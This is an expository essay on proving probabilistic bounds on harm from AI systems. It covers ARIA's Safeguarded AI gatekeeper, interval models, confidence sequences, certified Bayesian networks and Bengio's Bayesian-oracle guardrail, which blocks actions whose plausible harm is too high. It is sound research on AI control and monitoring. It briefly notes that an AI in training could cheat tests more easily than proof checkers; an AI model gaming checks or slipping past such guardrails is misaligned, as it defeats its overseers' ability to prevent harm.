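This bound can be almost exact. Suppose the ten-step device fails at a rate of 0.002 per step, but the fitted model has a rate of 0.001. The distance between them is 0.001, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.0199 on the probability of harm. The true probability is 0.0198. The two are close because every failure left out of the model leads directly to harm.

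The bound is nearly useless for the walker. With a distance of 0.05 per step, the added term reaches 0.95 after 60 steps and eventually approaches 1, although the true probability of ever reaching the hazard is only 0.134. The bound is this loose because the formula counts every disagreement as harm, even though a step in the wrong direction rarely takes the walker to the hazard. It is better here to put the uncertainty into the model before proving anything, as the proof with (9/11)^x does.

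The formula also assumes that ε limits the distance in every state the system might visit, and that the model's states include everything that affects what happens next. If a robot's wheels wear down and the model has no variable for wear, the distance may be tiny in the first week and large a year later.

Shortening the deployment also reduces the added term. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system run for a limited time and shutting it down unless a new verification succeeds. With ε still at 0.0001, a run of 100 steps has a guarantee of 0.990. Ten consecutive runs bring it back to 0.905, unless information gained between runs is used to improve the model or stop the system. They therefore also propose monitoring for signs that the world model is inaccurate and, if any appear, handing control to a trustworthy backup, because just switching off the controller of a moving car, for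 example, would be dangerous.

### Where ε comes from

The footnote starts from a reason to believe that ε is small and ends with what one "should believe", but a proof about the policy doesn't supply that reason.

One possible source is a record of the model's predictions. If the model predicts a single outcome at each step, an assessor needs about 30,000 independent steps without an error to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that ε is at most 0.0001. (The confidence level is how often such a procedure gives a correct limit over repeated samples.) The figure of 0.905 would then come from both a proof about the policy and a statistical estimate about the model.

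Stricter targets quickly become impossible to support this way. The aviation figure is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For a controller that makes ten decisions per second, keeping the added term below that rate requires ε to be no more than about three in a hundred trillion. Establishing that would require an error-free record of about 340,000 years.

Models that give probabilities are harder to test, because one observation rarely shows that such a model is wrong. Estimating the walker's probability of 0.6 to within 0.0001, at the same confidence level, takes about 90 million observed steps, even if every position obeys the same rule. If each state has its own probabilities, each state needs its own data, unless an assumption links the states.

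An AI system may also visit states missing from the record. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that using powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, and that one should therefore assume future conditions will differ from past ones. Data from the old conditions limits ε in the new ones only if there is reason to believe the two are alike.

In a sense, a Level 4 world model provides a proof for ε. If the model is a sound abstraction of a more detailed one, it allows for everything the detailed one allows for, so the simplification introduces no error on the unsafe side. The detailed model could still be wrong. Few people would worry much about that for the laws of physics within well-tested conditions, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect theory of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans. That presumably depends on facts about human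 cells, which one must infer from observations. Even with the proof, one must therefore estimate how likely the detailed model is to be wrong, though that estimate may be much easier to defend.

Software is a favourable case for formal verification because a program's behaviour follows from rules that people wrote down. But according to the paper, attackers have still broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

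### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first director set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only within agreed specifications. Modified frontier models would help experts write mathematical models of the relevant part of the world, and teams of people would audit these mathematical models. Other AI systems would search for proofs of probabilistic bounds and output certificates, and a formally verified program would check the certificates. A further training process would turn a powerful AI model into a neural network that is easier to verify.

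Like the 2024 definition, the desired guarantee combined sets with probabilities. For every starting condition in an infinite set of plausible ones, the probability of an unsafe course of events had to stay below a threshold. Dalrymple contrasted this with ordinary evaluations, which estimate how often a model misbehaves on a finite list of questions and can miss misbehaviour on others. The machine-learning part of the programme was to demonstrate, in simulation, a learned controller for a complex system. The controller had to have a verified bound and outperform uncertified controllers.

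Within months of its launch, the programme most closely associated with proved bounds was also prepared to fund estimated ones. A 2024 revision widened its plan "beyond sound bounds" to include estimates with only asymptotic guarantees, provided that the method used adversarial training. Dalrymple matched the new scope to Levels 7 to 9 of the verifier scale.

In April 2025, nine teams received funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that ARIA had later cancelled the main phase of machine-learning research, shortly before the application deadline, because AI was advancing faster than he had expected. Many of the abilities the phase was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway. He thought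 the selection would probably have ended with no winning team.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million intended for machine learning went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead. International agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. ARIA dropped its second call for work on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main application.

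By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. The projects will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Probabilistic certificates remain part of the theoretical work. The active grants in ARIA's *Funded projects* include one on supermartingale certificates, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, and one on modelling and verifying random systems, led by Radu Calinescu at the University of York. In Ammann's plan, one example of a specification is still an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. But the new applications depend much less on such limits. A typical security theorem shows that a program never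 reads memory it shouldn't, whatever its input, and involves no probability. The programme cancelled the phase that was meant to show a learned controller with a proved probabilistic bound outperforming uncertified alternatives.

### Cheaper proofs

The change of plan reflects how much easier AI has made it to find proofs. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees for even simple properties of software required highly specialised labour. They outlined an AI system that would translate mathematical literature into formal statements, try to prove them and train on its successes. They thought a complete version might be feasible "in the coming years". By late 2026, AI systems had found proofs of major open problems in mathematics, and proof-checking programs had accepted many of these proofs.

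Using a proof found by an AI requires trusting only the program that checks the proof, not the AI. The checker is also harder for an AI in training to cheat than a set of tests, as Dalrymple argued in the interview with ARIA. A program can pass every test and still fail in cases the tests didn't cover, whereas a proof must cover all cases.

Making proofs easier to produce could make a large practical difference. HACMS, an American defence research programme, has already shown that formally verified software can withstand sustained attack, even aboard a crewed helicopter. But such proofs have always become much harder to produce as systems grow, a problem Ammann hopes AI will remove. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA is testing this in eight-week sprints so that teams can set more ambitious goals as they go.

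The benefit is less certain for probabilistic certificates. Ammann expects AI to do the hard work of finding neural certificates, while a small, trusted program checks them with little computation. This is realistic for finite models, where checking a certificate takes one substitution per state. But much of the difficulty with the neural certificates in the last section was in checking them, because the number of grid cells grew so quickly with each added dimension. An AI might find an argument that avoids the grid, but it would have to find one for each kind of system.

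Making proofs easier to produce does not change ε. If better AI lowered the proved bound for the 1,000-step policy from 0.01 to one in a billion, the bound on the probability of harm in the real world would fall only from 0.105 to 0.095. Easier proofs don't correct errors in the specification either, because a checker can confirm that a policy satisfies a formal definition of harm-free behaviour, but not that the definition matches what people meant. Ammann accepts this and writes that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then audit carefully.

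Making proofs easier to produce can still help indirectly, because it lets engineers assume less. They can replace a single probability with a range, or allow several kinds of human behaviour instead of one, and leave the harder proof to an AI. A wider model is less likely to exclude the truth, but it usually gives a weaker bound, as it did for the walker. A prover can calculate how much any proposed range weakens the bound, but engineers need evidence about the walker to tell whether the range is wide enough.

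## Proofs about models learned from data

A record of past steps can be used to decide how wide a range of models a proof must cover. The proof can then hold for every model in that range, and the remaining doubt is whether the range excludes the true model because the data were unrepresentative. A proof can also start from a Bayesian posterior and bound a probability that the posterior defines. Both methods give theorems about learned models, but only the first limits how often unrepresentative data can lead to a wrong conclusion.

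### A third number for the device

The ten-step device failed 3 times in 3,000 recorded steps. Instead of fitting one failure rate, an engineer can ask which rates are too high to be compatible with so few failures. At a rate of 0.00258 per step, 3,000 steps produce three or fewer failures only 5 per cent of the time, and at higher rates this happens even less often. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to turn counts into limits, therefore gives 0.00258 as the 95 per cent upper limit. For every rate up to that limit,

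probability of harm ≤ 1 − (1 − 0.00258)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0255.

This is almost twice the Bayesian average of 0.0132 and about two and a half times the 0.00996 from the fitted model.

The result has the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the probability of harm is at most p", where δ is 0.05 and p is 0.0255 in this case. Whatever the true failure rate is, at least 95 per cent of logs of this length will give a limit at or above it. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent increases p only to 0.043.

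A Bayesian can also compute a 95 per cent limit, the rate below which 95 per cent of the posterior weight lies. Under a uniform prior, this limit is 0.00258 too. The two limits mean different things, but their values agree here because the Bayesian limit for this log equals the Clopper–Pearson limit for a log with one more successful step.

Suppose a factory makes only devices with a failure rate of 0.003. About 98 per cent of their logs record four or more failures, and the Clopper–Pearson limit is then correct. The other 2 per cent record three or fewer, which gives a limit of at most 0.00258, below the true rate. The procedure is therefore correct more often than its stated 95 per cent, but it is wrong for every device whose log records exactly three failures. The confidence level is an average over all possible logs and does not carry over to the particular log observed.

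The Bayesian 95 per cent applies to the actual log, but it depends on the prior. With the worst-case prior from Salako and Muhammad's theorem for this device, about 97 per cent of the posterior probability was near a rate of 0.011. An assessor with that prior would assign a probability of only 0.03 to the rate being below 0.00258, but the confidence statement would not change.

In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) avoid Bayesian limits when checking unknown systems because they see no way to justify a prior for such systems in general. They also reject several popular formulas that reach the stated confidence only on average over all possible rates. A safety argument concerns one system with one rate, and these formulas may fall short of the stated confidence at that rate.

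### Intervals instead of probabilities

The device has one unknown probability, but a Markov decision process can have thousands. An interval Markov decision process replaces each probability with a range, so it represents every decision process whose probabilities lie in those ranges.

To build a model from data, engineers count how often the controller took each action in each state and how often each next state followed. They treat each transition as an event that either happens or doesn't, and compute an interval for its probability. All the intervals must contain their true probabilities at once, so the engineers divide the permitted error δ among them. With 1,000 transitions and δ = 0.05, each interval may have at most a 0.005 per cent chance of missing its true probability. The chance that any of them misses is then at most the sum of these chances, 0.05.

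If every interval contains the true probability, the true process belongs to the set, and anything proved for every member of the set holds for it. A solver computes the highest probability of harm in the set with a version of value iteration that uses the worst permitted transition probabilities in each state. It gives every next state its lowest permitted probability, then assigns the remainder to the most dangerous next states first, up to their upper limits. The confidence 1 − δ applies only to the claim that the true process is in the set. The rest of the argument is an ordinary proof, and the solver needs a sound upper bound, as it does for a known model.

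Take the unattended machine again, which each second may break down dangerously, be switched off for good or keep running, but suppose nobody knows the probabilities. Engineers watch it for ten million seconds, nearly four months, and restart it after every stop. They see five breakdowns and five switch-offs. Let them split the 5 per cent error equally between the two limits that matter. The probability of a breakdown is then at most 1.17 in a million per second, and that of a switch-off is at least 0.162 in a million. In the worst machine that fits these limits, the probability of eventually breaking down is

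1.17 ÷ (1.17 + 0.162) ≈ 0.88.

With the original, equal probabilities, the true figure is 0.5. Part of the gap comes from analysing the data clumsily. How long the machine runs has no effect on how it ends, so an engineer can ignore the seconds in which it kept running and look only at the ten stops, five of which were harmful. Applying Clopper–Pearson directly to those stops gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.78.

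Meggendorfer and colleagues save data in a similar way. Their method uses the graph of possible transitions to find probabilities that cannot affect the answer, and allocates none of δ to them. They also replace Hoeffding's inequality, which most earlier tools used and which allows the same margin of error whether an event is common or rare. For the device, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 0.0233 on the failure rate, nine times the Clopper–Pearson limit, and a ten-step bound of 0.21. In their experiments, the improvements together reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

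A log that lacks a crucial event can't give a useful bound on its own. If the engineers had seen no switch-offs, the lower limit on the probability of a switch-off would be zero. The worst machine in the set would then run until it broke down, and the bound would be 1. Without a time limit, a tiny probability can lead to a very different result from a probability of zero, and engineers can't distinguish the two from a finite log. These methods therefore usually assume that engineers know which transitions are possible. Engineers who don't know this need a lower limit on the smallest non-zero probability in the system, so that after enough data they can conclude they have probably seen every possible transition.

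### Testing until the answer looks good

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee applies to a log whose length is fixed in advance. In practice, tools often collect some data, compute the bound, and collect more if the bound is too loose. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found that most published methods of this kind allow an error probability of δ in each round rather than across all rounds together, which invalidates their proofs of correctness.

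Suppose an engineer may release the device only if the 95 per cent limit on its failure rate is below 0.003, and checks the limit after every step. If the true rate is exactly 0.003, any single check has at most a 5 per cent chance of giving a limit that is too low. But the engineer keeps going until one does, which will eventually happen with probability 1. The observed failure rate gets ever closer to 0.003, but the margin of error also shrinks, and with enough steps the observed rate will at some point differ from 0.003 by more than any chosen multiple of that margin.

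A confidence sequence fixes this by providing a limit after every step. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these limits are correct, however long testing goes on. Engineers can build one using Ville's inequality, which bounds the probability that a gambler in a fair game ever reaches a given sum. For each candidate failure rate q, the engineer imagines a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on every step, at odds that would be fair if q were the true rate. If q is the true rate, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20. The engineer rejects every rate whose gambler has reached £20, so the chance of ever rejecting the true rate is at most 5 per cent.

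The gambler can predict the next step with a Bayesian forecast that starts from a uniform prior. On the device's log, this gambler rules out all rates above about 0.0059, which gives a ten-step bound of 0.058. That is a little over twice the bound of 0.0255 for a log of fixed length, because the new bound must hold no matter when the log is stopped. The prior serves only as a betting strategy, so a bad one would win less money and give a looser limit, but the limit would still be valid.

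Kueffner and colleagues tested several confidence sequences, including ones like this, on unknown decision processes. Their tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best, even though it also repaired the error. Much of the gain comes from combining successive looks at the same data, whereas the crude repair gives each round its own share of δ, as if each look were a separate experiment.

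### Unknown noise and changing systems

Interval models can also represent continuous systems. Badings (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, designs controllers for systems whose random disturbances have an unknown distribution. The method divides the continuous states into regions and uses samples of the noise to compute intervals for the probabilities of moving between regions. A guarantee proved for the interval model then holds for the original system, with the chosen confidence. Some of the resulting models had hundreds of millions of transitions. With Hoeffding's inequality and a δ of 0.05, splitting δ among 100 million transitions makes each interval only about 2.4 times as wide. Getting enough samples for each transition is a much bigger problem.

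Caution usually reduces performance. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of learning a model while choosing a policy for the model's worst case in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. Their six test problems included a slippery grid with 1,450 transitions and a betting game with 1,502, and they ran each experiment 100 times. Policies based on single fitted probabilities often did worse in the true process than the fitted model predicted. The three interval methods mostly erred by underestimating performance.

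Their own method, linearly updating intervals, was the first to find an optimal policy in every problem. It starts with a wide interval for each probability, treats it as if it came from a small number of imaginary observations, and averages it with the real ones. If the upper end starts at u with a strength of n observations, then after k occurrences in N trials it moves to

(n × u + k) ÷ (n + N),

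and the lower end moves in the same way.

These intervals have no confidence level because their width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the error in an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. Suppose the device's log had 3,000 failures in three million steps. A single update from an interval of nearly 0 to 1, with a strength of ten, gives a range from 0.0010000 to 0.0010033. The typical sampling error is about 0.000018, several times the width of that range, so such a range would contain the true rate only about 7 per cent of the time. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that the learned intervals may exclude the true process, but reports that they have worked well in experiments.

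In return, the method can adapt. When Suilen and colleagues changed the transition probabilities partway through a run, linearly updating intervals recovered and found the new optimal policy. They left the intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality out of that test because their guarantee means nothing once the process has changed. (For those intervals, the paper's printed formula also divides the width among the transitions, where the theorem requires dividing the permitted error. Intervals that narrow would not carry the guarantee even in a fixed environment.)

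### Certifying a Bayesian neural network

Counting transitions works when the same states keep recurring. They rarely do in a continuous system, so engineers often train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over its weights instead of a single setting, and each setting is a possible model of how the system behaves.

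Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove lower bounds on the probability that a controller reaches a goal within a fixed number of steps without first entering an unsafe region. This is the probability that the learned posterior implies, and the proof does not use a data set of true trajectories.

The computation works backwards from the goal. It first divides the state space into small boxes and gives those inside the goal a lower bound of 1 on the probability of success. For every other box, it samples weights from the posterior and surrounds each sample with a small range of similar weights. Interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, then gives a region containing every state that could come next from any state in the box under any weights in the range, except those caused by the rarest noise.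 If the whole region lies in boxes that already have a lower bound of at least v, the computation adds the range's posterior probability to a total. The bound for the box is v times this total, reduced slightly for the noise left out. Repeating this for each time step gives a bound for the whole trajectory.

In the main tests, a simulated puck with two position and two velocity coordinates had to steer around obstacles. The learned model was a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. Wicker and colleagues certified an ordinary learned controller and then one they had optimised to make the proved bound as high as possible.

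| Obstacle layout | Controller | Success in simulation | Average proved lower bound | Share of states with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | Learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| One obstacle | Optimised | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| Three obstacles | Learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 |
| Three obstacles | Optimised | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| Zigzag | Learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
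| Zigzag | Optimised | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 |

The proved averages cover the whole state space, including places from which success may be impossible, so these columns exaggerate how loose the bounds are. An earlier version of the work, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), compared the proved bound with the simulated success rate for the same starting states. The bound was 0.444 and the simulated rate 0.738 for a learned puck controller, compared with 0.960 and 0.986 for the optimised controller. So the bounds can be quite tight when the controller is designed with the proof in mind. But a bound of 0.960 still allows up to a 4 per cent chance of failure, far more than most safety cases could accept.

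Certification also takes a lot of computation. Certifying 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds for deeper networks. In one comparison, the average bound fell from 0.811 with one hidden layer to 0.621 with three, although drawing more samples of the weights raised it to 0.867 and took 50% more time.

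A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns an approximation to the network's posterior, because nobody can compute the exact one. Wicker and colleagues compared two approximations, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference, and learned a separate controller with each. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples that would converge to the posterior if it ran forever. Variational inference fits a simpler, Gaussian distribution and tends to understate uncertainty. In the one-obstacle layout, the average proved bound was 0.212 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.399 with variational inference, while the controllers' success rates in simulation were much closer, at 0.789 and 0.832. Wicker and colleagues attribute the higher bound to variational inference's lower uncertainty, which makes a posterior easier to certify even when it is overconfident.

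Their model also redraws the weights from the posterior at every time step, as if the laws governing the puck kept changing. A Bayesian who believes in one fixed but unknown law would keep the same weights for the whole trajectory. For the device's ten steps, the choice hardly matters, since both versions give 0.0132. But if a backup protects the device, so that harm requires two particular steps to both fail, the posterior probability of harm is 2.22 in a million with one fixed but unknown rate and 1.78 in a million with a new rate drawn for each step. The second figure is a fifth lower because redrawing ignores the fact that a device with a high failure rate has that rate at every step. A sound bound for the redrawn model can therefore be too low for the fixed-rate posterior, which is the one most people would have in mind.

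### Limits on an exact posterior

For smaller models, a proof can cover the exact posterior. These models are probabilistic programs, ordinary code that makes random draws and weights each run by how well it fits the data. The device's Bayesian calculation can be written as a very short program that draws a failure rate q between 0 and 1, weights it by q³(1 − q)²⁹⁹⁷, and returns the probability of a failure in ten steps.

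Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, bound such a posterior by running the program on ranges of values. Applied to the device, this method divides the failure rates from 0 to 0.01 into 100 equal cells and treats everything above 0.01 as one more. For each cell, it finds the lowest and highest weight and the lowest and highest probability of harm. Adding up the lowest values gives a lower limit on the total, and adding up the highest gives an upper limit. Dividing these by similar limits on the total weight shows that the posterior predictive probability of harm must lie between 0.0112 and 0.0156, or between 0.01320 and 0.01325 with 10,000 cells. The calculation involves no randomness, and the exact value is always inside the limits.

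The published method extends this to programs with loops and recursion, where the number of random draws may have no limit. It follows each path through the program up to a set depth, then uses crude bounds on whatever the rest could do. Beutner and colleagues proved that the true posterior always lies between the resulting bounds and that, under fairly mild conditions on the program, these bounds can be made as tight as desired.

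Their tool, GuBPI, gave tight ranges on many small benchmark programs without data. For one, it took 0.72 seconds to bound a probability between 0.6134 and 0.6135. Its widest range in that set was 0.8682 to 0.9666, which took 27 seconds, while an earlier tool gave 0.44 to 3.1 for the same question. On four of the 18 benchmark questions, the two tools' ranges did not overlap, so at least one supposedly guaranteed range was wrong each time. Beutner and colleagues report that a simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI on three of the four.

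The best demonstration concerns a lost pedestrian who starts somewhere within 3 km of home and wanders back and forth at random until reaching it. A step counter shows that the pedestrian walked about 1.1 km in total, and the task is to infer where the walk started. Two standard sampling programs gave clearly different answers. GuBPI took 84 minutes to compute bounds that ruled out one of these answers, which came from an implementation of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in Pyro, a widely used package. The error appears to have come from an undocumented assumption that every run makes the same number of random draws. A statistical test of the sampler was still inconclusive after 32 hours, and Beutner and colleagues estimated that a conclusive test would take more than 300 hours.

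Size is again the obstacle, because each added unknown multiplies the number of cells. On a simple model with two clusters of data, GuBPI took 39 seconds in one dimension and four hours in two. Beutner and colleagues recommend it mainly for testing other inference software and for small problems that need a guarantee.

A later method avoids dividing up continuous ranges by allowing only whole-number variables. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) illustrates it with a puzzle. Someone throws a die until a six appears, and the task is to find the expected number of throws, given that every throw was even. The answer is 1.5, because a long run of throws is unlikely to be all even. Most people answer three, as if the die had only the faces 2, 4 and 6.

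A computer can follow such a program for a few rounds and keep track of the runs that have not finished. After five throws, the unfinished runs make up 1/243 of the original probability. Counting them all against a one-throw game gives a lower bound of 0.659 on the posterior probability of a single throw, and counting them all in favour gives an upper bound of 0.675. The true value is two thirds. Quatmann and Katoen used undecided runs in much the same way to bound the probability of reaching harm. The probability of the unfinished runs is not enough to bound an average such as the 1.5, because an unfinished run might go on for any length of time. To bound averages, Zaiser and colleagues look for a proof that the probability of long runs falls off exponentially. They found one for most examples in the literature, but the search does not scale to very large programs.

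### Which assumptions remain

A theorem can bound a Bayesian posterior just as it can bound a fitted model, so a result can be both proved and Bayesian. The methods differ in what they assume.

| | Interval model | Bayesian neural network | Probabilistic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the theorem covers | Every process in the set | One approximate posterior | The exact posterior |
| Independent samples | Assumed | Assumed in the usual training | Assumed if the program treats them so |
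| Fixed process | Assumed | Assumed when learning the weights | Assumed unless the program models change |
| Known form | The states and possible transitions | The network's architecture and the noise | The whole program |
| Prior | None | On the weights | Written into the program |
| Chance that the data mislead | At most δ | No limit | No limit |

An interval model needs no prior, but its states must capture everything relevant to what happens next. If the device fails more often when it is hot and nobody recorded the temperature, neighbouring steps in the log are not independent, and the 95 per cent figure may be badly wrong. A Bayesian program could include temperature as an unobserved quantity, and the proof would account for it, but the modeller would then have to supply a prior for how temperature varies and how it affects the device.

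The last row of the table matters most for a safety case. Suppose the device came from the factory where every failure rate is 0.003, and its log shows only three failures by luck. The true probability of harm in ten steps is then 0.0296. The interval method's limit of 0.0255 is too low, but the method guarantees that at most 5 per cent of logs give a limit below the true probability. The guaranteed bounds on the posterior, 0.01320 and 0.01325, are correct, but both are less than half the true probability. Using more cells would narrow the gap between the bounds without moving them closer to 0.0296.

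## A theorem that bounds true harm from a posterior

A posterior can mislead even when it is calculated exactly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proved in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025) that it can still yield an upper limit on the true probability of harm, at a confidence level the user chooses. The method uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, rather than averaging over all theories.

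The "oracle" in the paper's title is an imaginary machine that returns exact posteriors, however much computing that would take. The bound is intended for use in a guardrail, a check that blocks an action when its computed probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Bengio explains in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the check assesses each action as it comes up.

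### What the theorem assumes

An unknown process produces a series of observations. Each theory gives a probability to every possible series and a probability of harm to any proposed action, based on the context and the data so far. Harm is a yes-or-no variable. The theories form a list, which may be infinite, and each has a prior probability.

The theorem's main assumption is realizability, which means that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note on the theorem, objects that nobody can check this assumption without already having an adequate model of the world.

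The uniform prior from the device example doesn't qualify, because it gives each failure rate a probability of zero. A prior spread over a grid of 1,024 rates would qualify if the true rate was exactly one of them.

### Independent data

The simpler half of the paper assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that no two theories describe the same distribution. Proposition 3.1 states that, with probability 1, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate. Therefore, after some number of observations N, the true theory always has the highest posterior.

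The proof relies on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. By this theorem, if the true theory were drawn at random from the prior, the posterior would converge on it with probability 1. Any theories for which convergence fails must therefore have a combined prior of zero, so convergence holds for every theory with a prior above zero.

Proposition 3.3 uses this result to put an upper bound on the true probability of harm. For a proposed action, multiply each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it gives, and pick the theory with the largest product. Once N observations have passed, the picked theory gives a probability of harm at least as high as the true probability. If the picked theory is not the true theory, it has a lower posterior, so its product can only be as large if it gives a higher probability of harm.

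The proposition holds for every action and context once N has passed, but it gives no value for N, and an assessor can't tell from the data whether N has passed. Suppose the ten-step device fails at a rate of 0.002 per step and the only rival theory has a rate of 0.001, with equal priors. After 3,000 steps there is still about a 28 per cent chance that the wrong rate has the higher posterior probability. N can be far larger when a false theory assigns nearly the same probabilities as the true one to everything in the record. Such a theory may still be badly wrong about the harm from an untried action.

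### Dependent data

An AI system's actions affect what it observes next, and the world changes, so it is unrealistic to assume that observations are independent. Without that assumption, the posterior of the true theory may never approach 1, because a false theory could make the same predictions about all future observations. But the true theory's posterior is unlikely to fall very far.

Let w be the posterior of the true theory at some moment, and let z be the next observation. The true theory gives z the probability P(z). Averaging over all theories, weighted by their current posteriors, gives it the probability M(z). By Bayes' rule, the new posterior of the true theory is w × P(z)/M(z), so its inverse is (1/w) × M(z)/P(z). The true process produces z with probability P(z), and the expected value of the new inverse is therefore

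(1/w) × the sum over z of P(z) × M(z)/P(z) = (1/w) × the sum over z of M(z) ≤ 1/w.

P(z) cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to at most 1, so the inverse posterior of the true theory is a supermartingale. For the device with possible failure rates of 0.001 and 0.002, equal priors and a true rate of 0.002, the inverse starts at 2. A failure lowers it to 1.5 and a success raises it to 2.001. Its expected value after one trial is 0.002 × 1.5 + 0.998 × 2.001, which is 2 again.

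The inverse of the true theory's posterior starts at 1 divided by the prior. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Equivalently, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior (Proposition 4.2). If the prior is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the posterior never falls below 0.0005, with probability at least 0.95.

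This is another form of the betting argument behind confidence sequences. A theory's prior divided by its posterior equals the wealth of a gambler who started with £1 and bet against that theory using the Bayesian forecast. So 1 − δ is a confidence level, not a degree of belief.

Bengio and colleagues also show that the lower bound on the true theory's posterior can't be made much higher in general. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of only 0.05, a rival theory gives it a probability of 1, and both give the same probabilities to all later observations. If that first observation occurs, a prior of 0.01 for the true theory drops to a posterior of about 0.000505, and later data can't raise it because both theories predict that data equally well.

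A first limit on harm, Proposition 4.3, follows directly. The true theory's probability of harm equals its product (posterior times probability of harm) divided by its posterior. Its product is no larger than the largest product of any theory, and its posterior is probably no smaller than δ times its prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

true probability of harm ≤ largest product ÷ (δ × prior of the true theory).

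Dividing by such a small number often gives a limit above 1, which is useless.

Proposition 4.5 is stronger because it considers only plausible theories when finding the highest probability of harm. Theories are ranked by posterior, highest first, and a theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. The combined posterior is never more than 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α is plausible. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, Proposition 4.2 implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is plausible at every moment. In that case, the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories is at least the true probability, for every action and at every moment.

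We can apply this to the device by replacing the continuum of failure rates with 1,024 equally likely ones, from 0.0001 to 0.1024 in steps of 0.0001, and setting δ to 0.05. With 3 failures in 3,000 steps, the highest plausible rate is 0.0050, so the probability of harm in ten steps is at most 0.049. The posterior average of that probability is still about 0.0132. For the unlucky device from the factory, whose true probability of harm was 0.0296, the average is far too low, but the new limit is correct. The confidence sequence gave a slightly higher limit, 0.058, because its prior also covered rates above 0.1024.

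### Three theories and one action

A guardrail that uses the worst plausible theory can behave quite differently from one that uses the average. Suppose three theories remain when an AI system proposes an action.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The posterior predictive probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.0108. Theory C contributes five sixths of it despite having only 1 per cent of the weight.

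With α = 0.05, theory B is plausible, because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99. Theory C is not, because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. The worst plausible probability of harm is therefore 0.01, slightly below the average. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.0105 would block the action if it used the average but allow it if it used the worst plausible probability. With α = 0.005, theory C becomes plausible and the worst plausible probability of harm rises to 0.9. The rule from Proposition 3.3 also selects theory C, which has the largest product, and returns 0.9.

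The average changes gradually as a theory gains or loses weight. The worst-case rule either ignores theory C or treats it as certain, and a small change in the required confidence can decide which. If the three theories started with equal priors, 95 per cent confidence requires α below 0.0167, which allows theory C to be left out, so the limit is 0.01. Proposition 4.3 gives 0.54 for the same case. At 97 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.01, so theory C must be included and the limit is 0.9.

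### The cost of a small prior

The theorem requires α to be below δ times the prior of the true theory, and that prior shrinks as the list of theories grows. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005.

Richer lists of hypotheses need much smaller values of α. In the February 2024 essay, Bengio suggested that hypotheses could be computer programs, with a program described in L bits given a prior proportional to 2^−L. A true theory with a prior of 2^−100 would need α below about 4 × 10^−32, and 100 bits is only about a dozen typed characters. If the shortest correct description of the relevant part of the world took a kilobyte, α would need more than 2,400 zeros after the decimal point.

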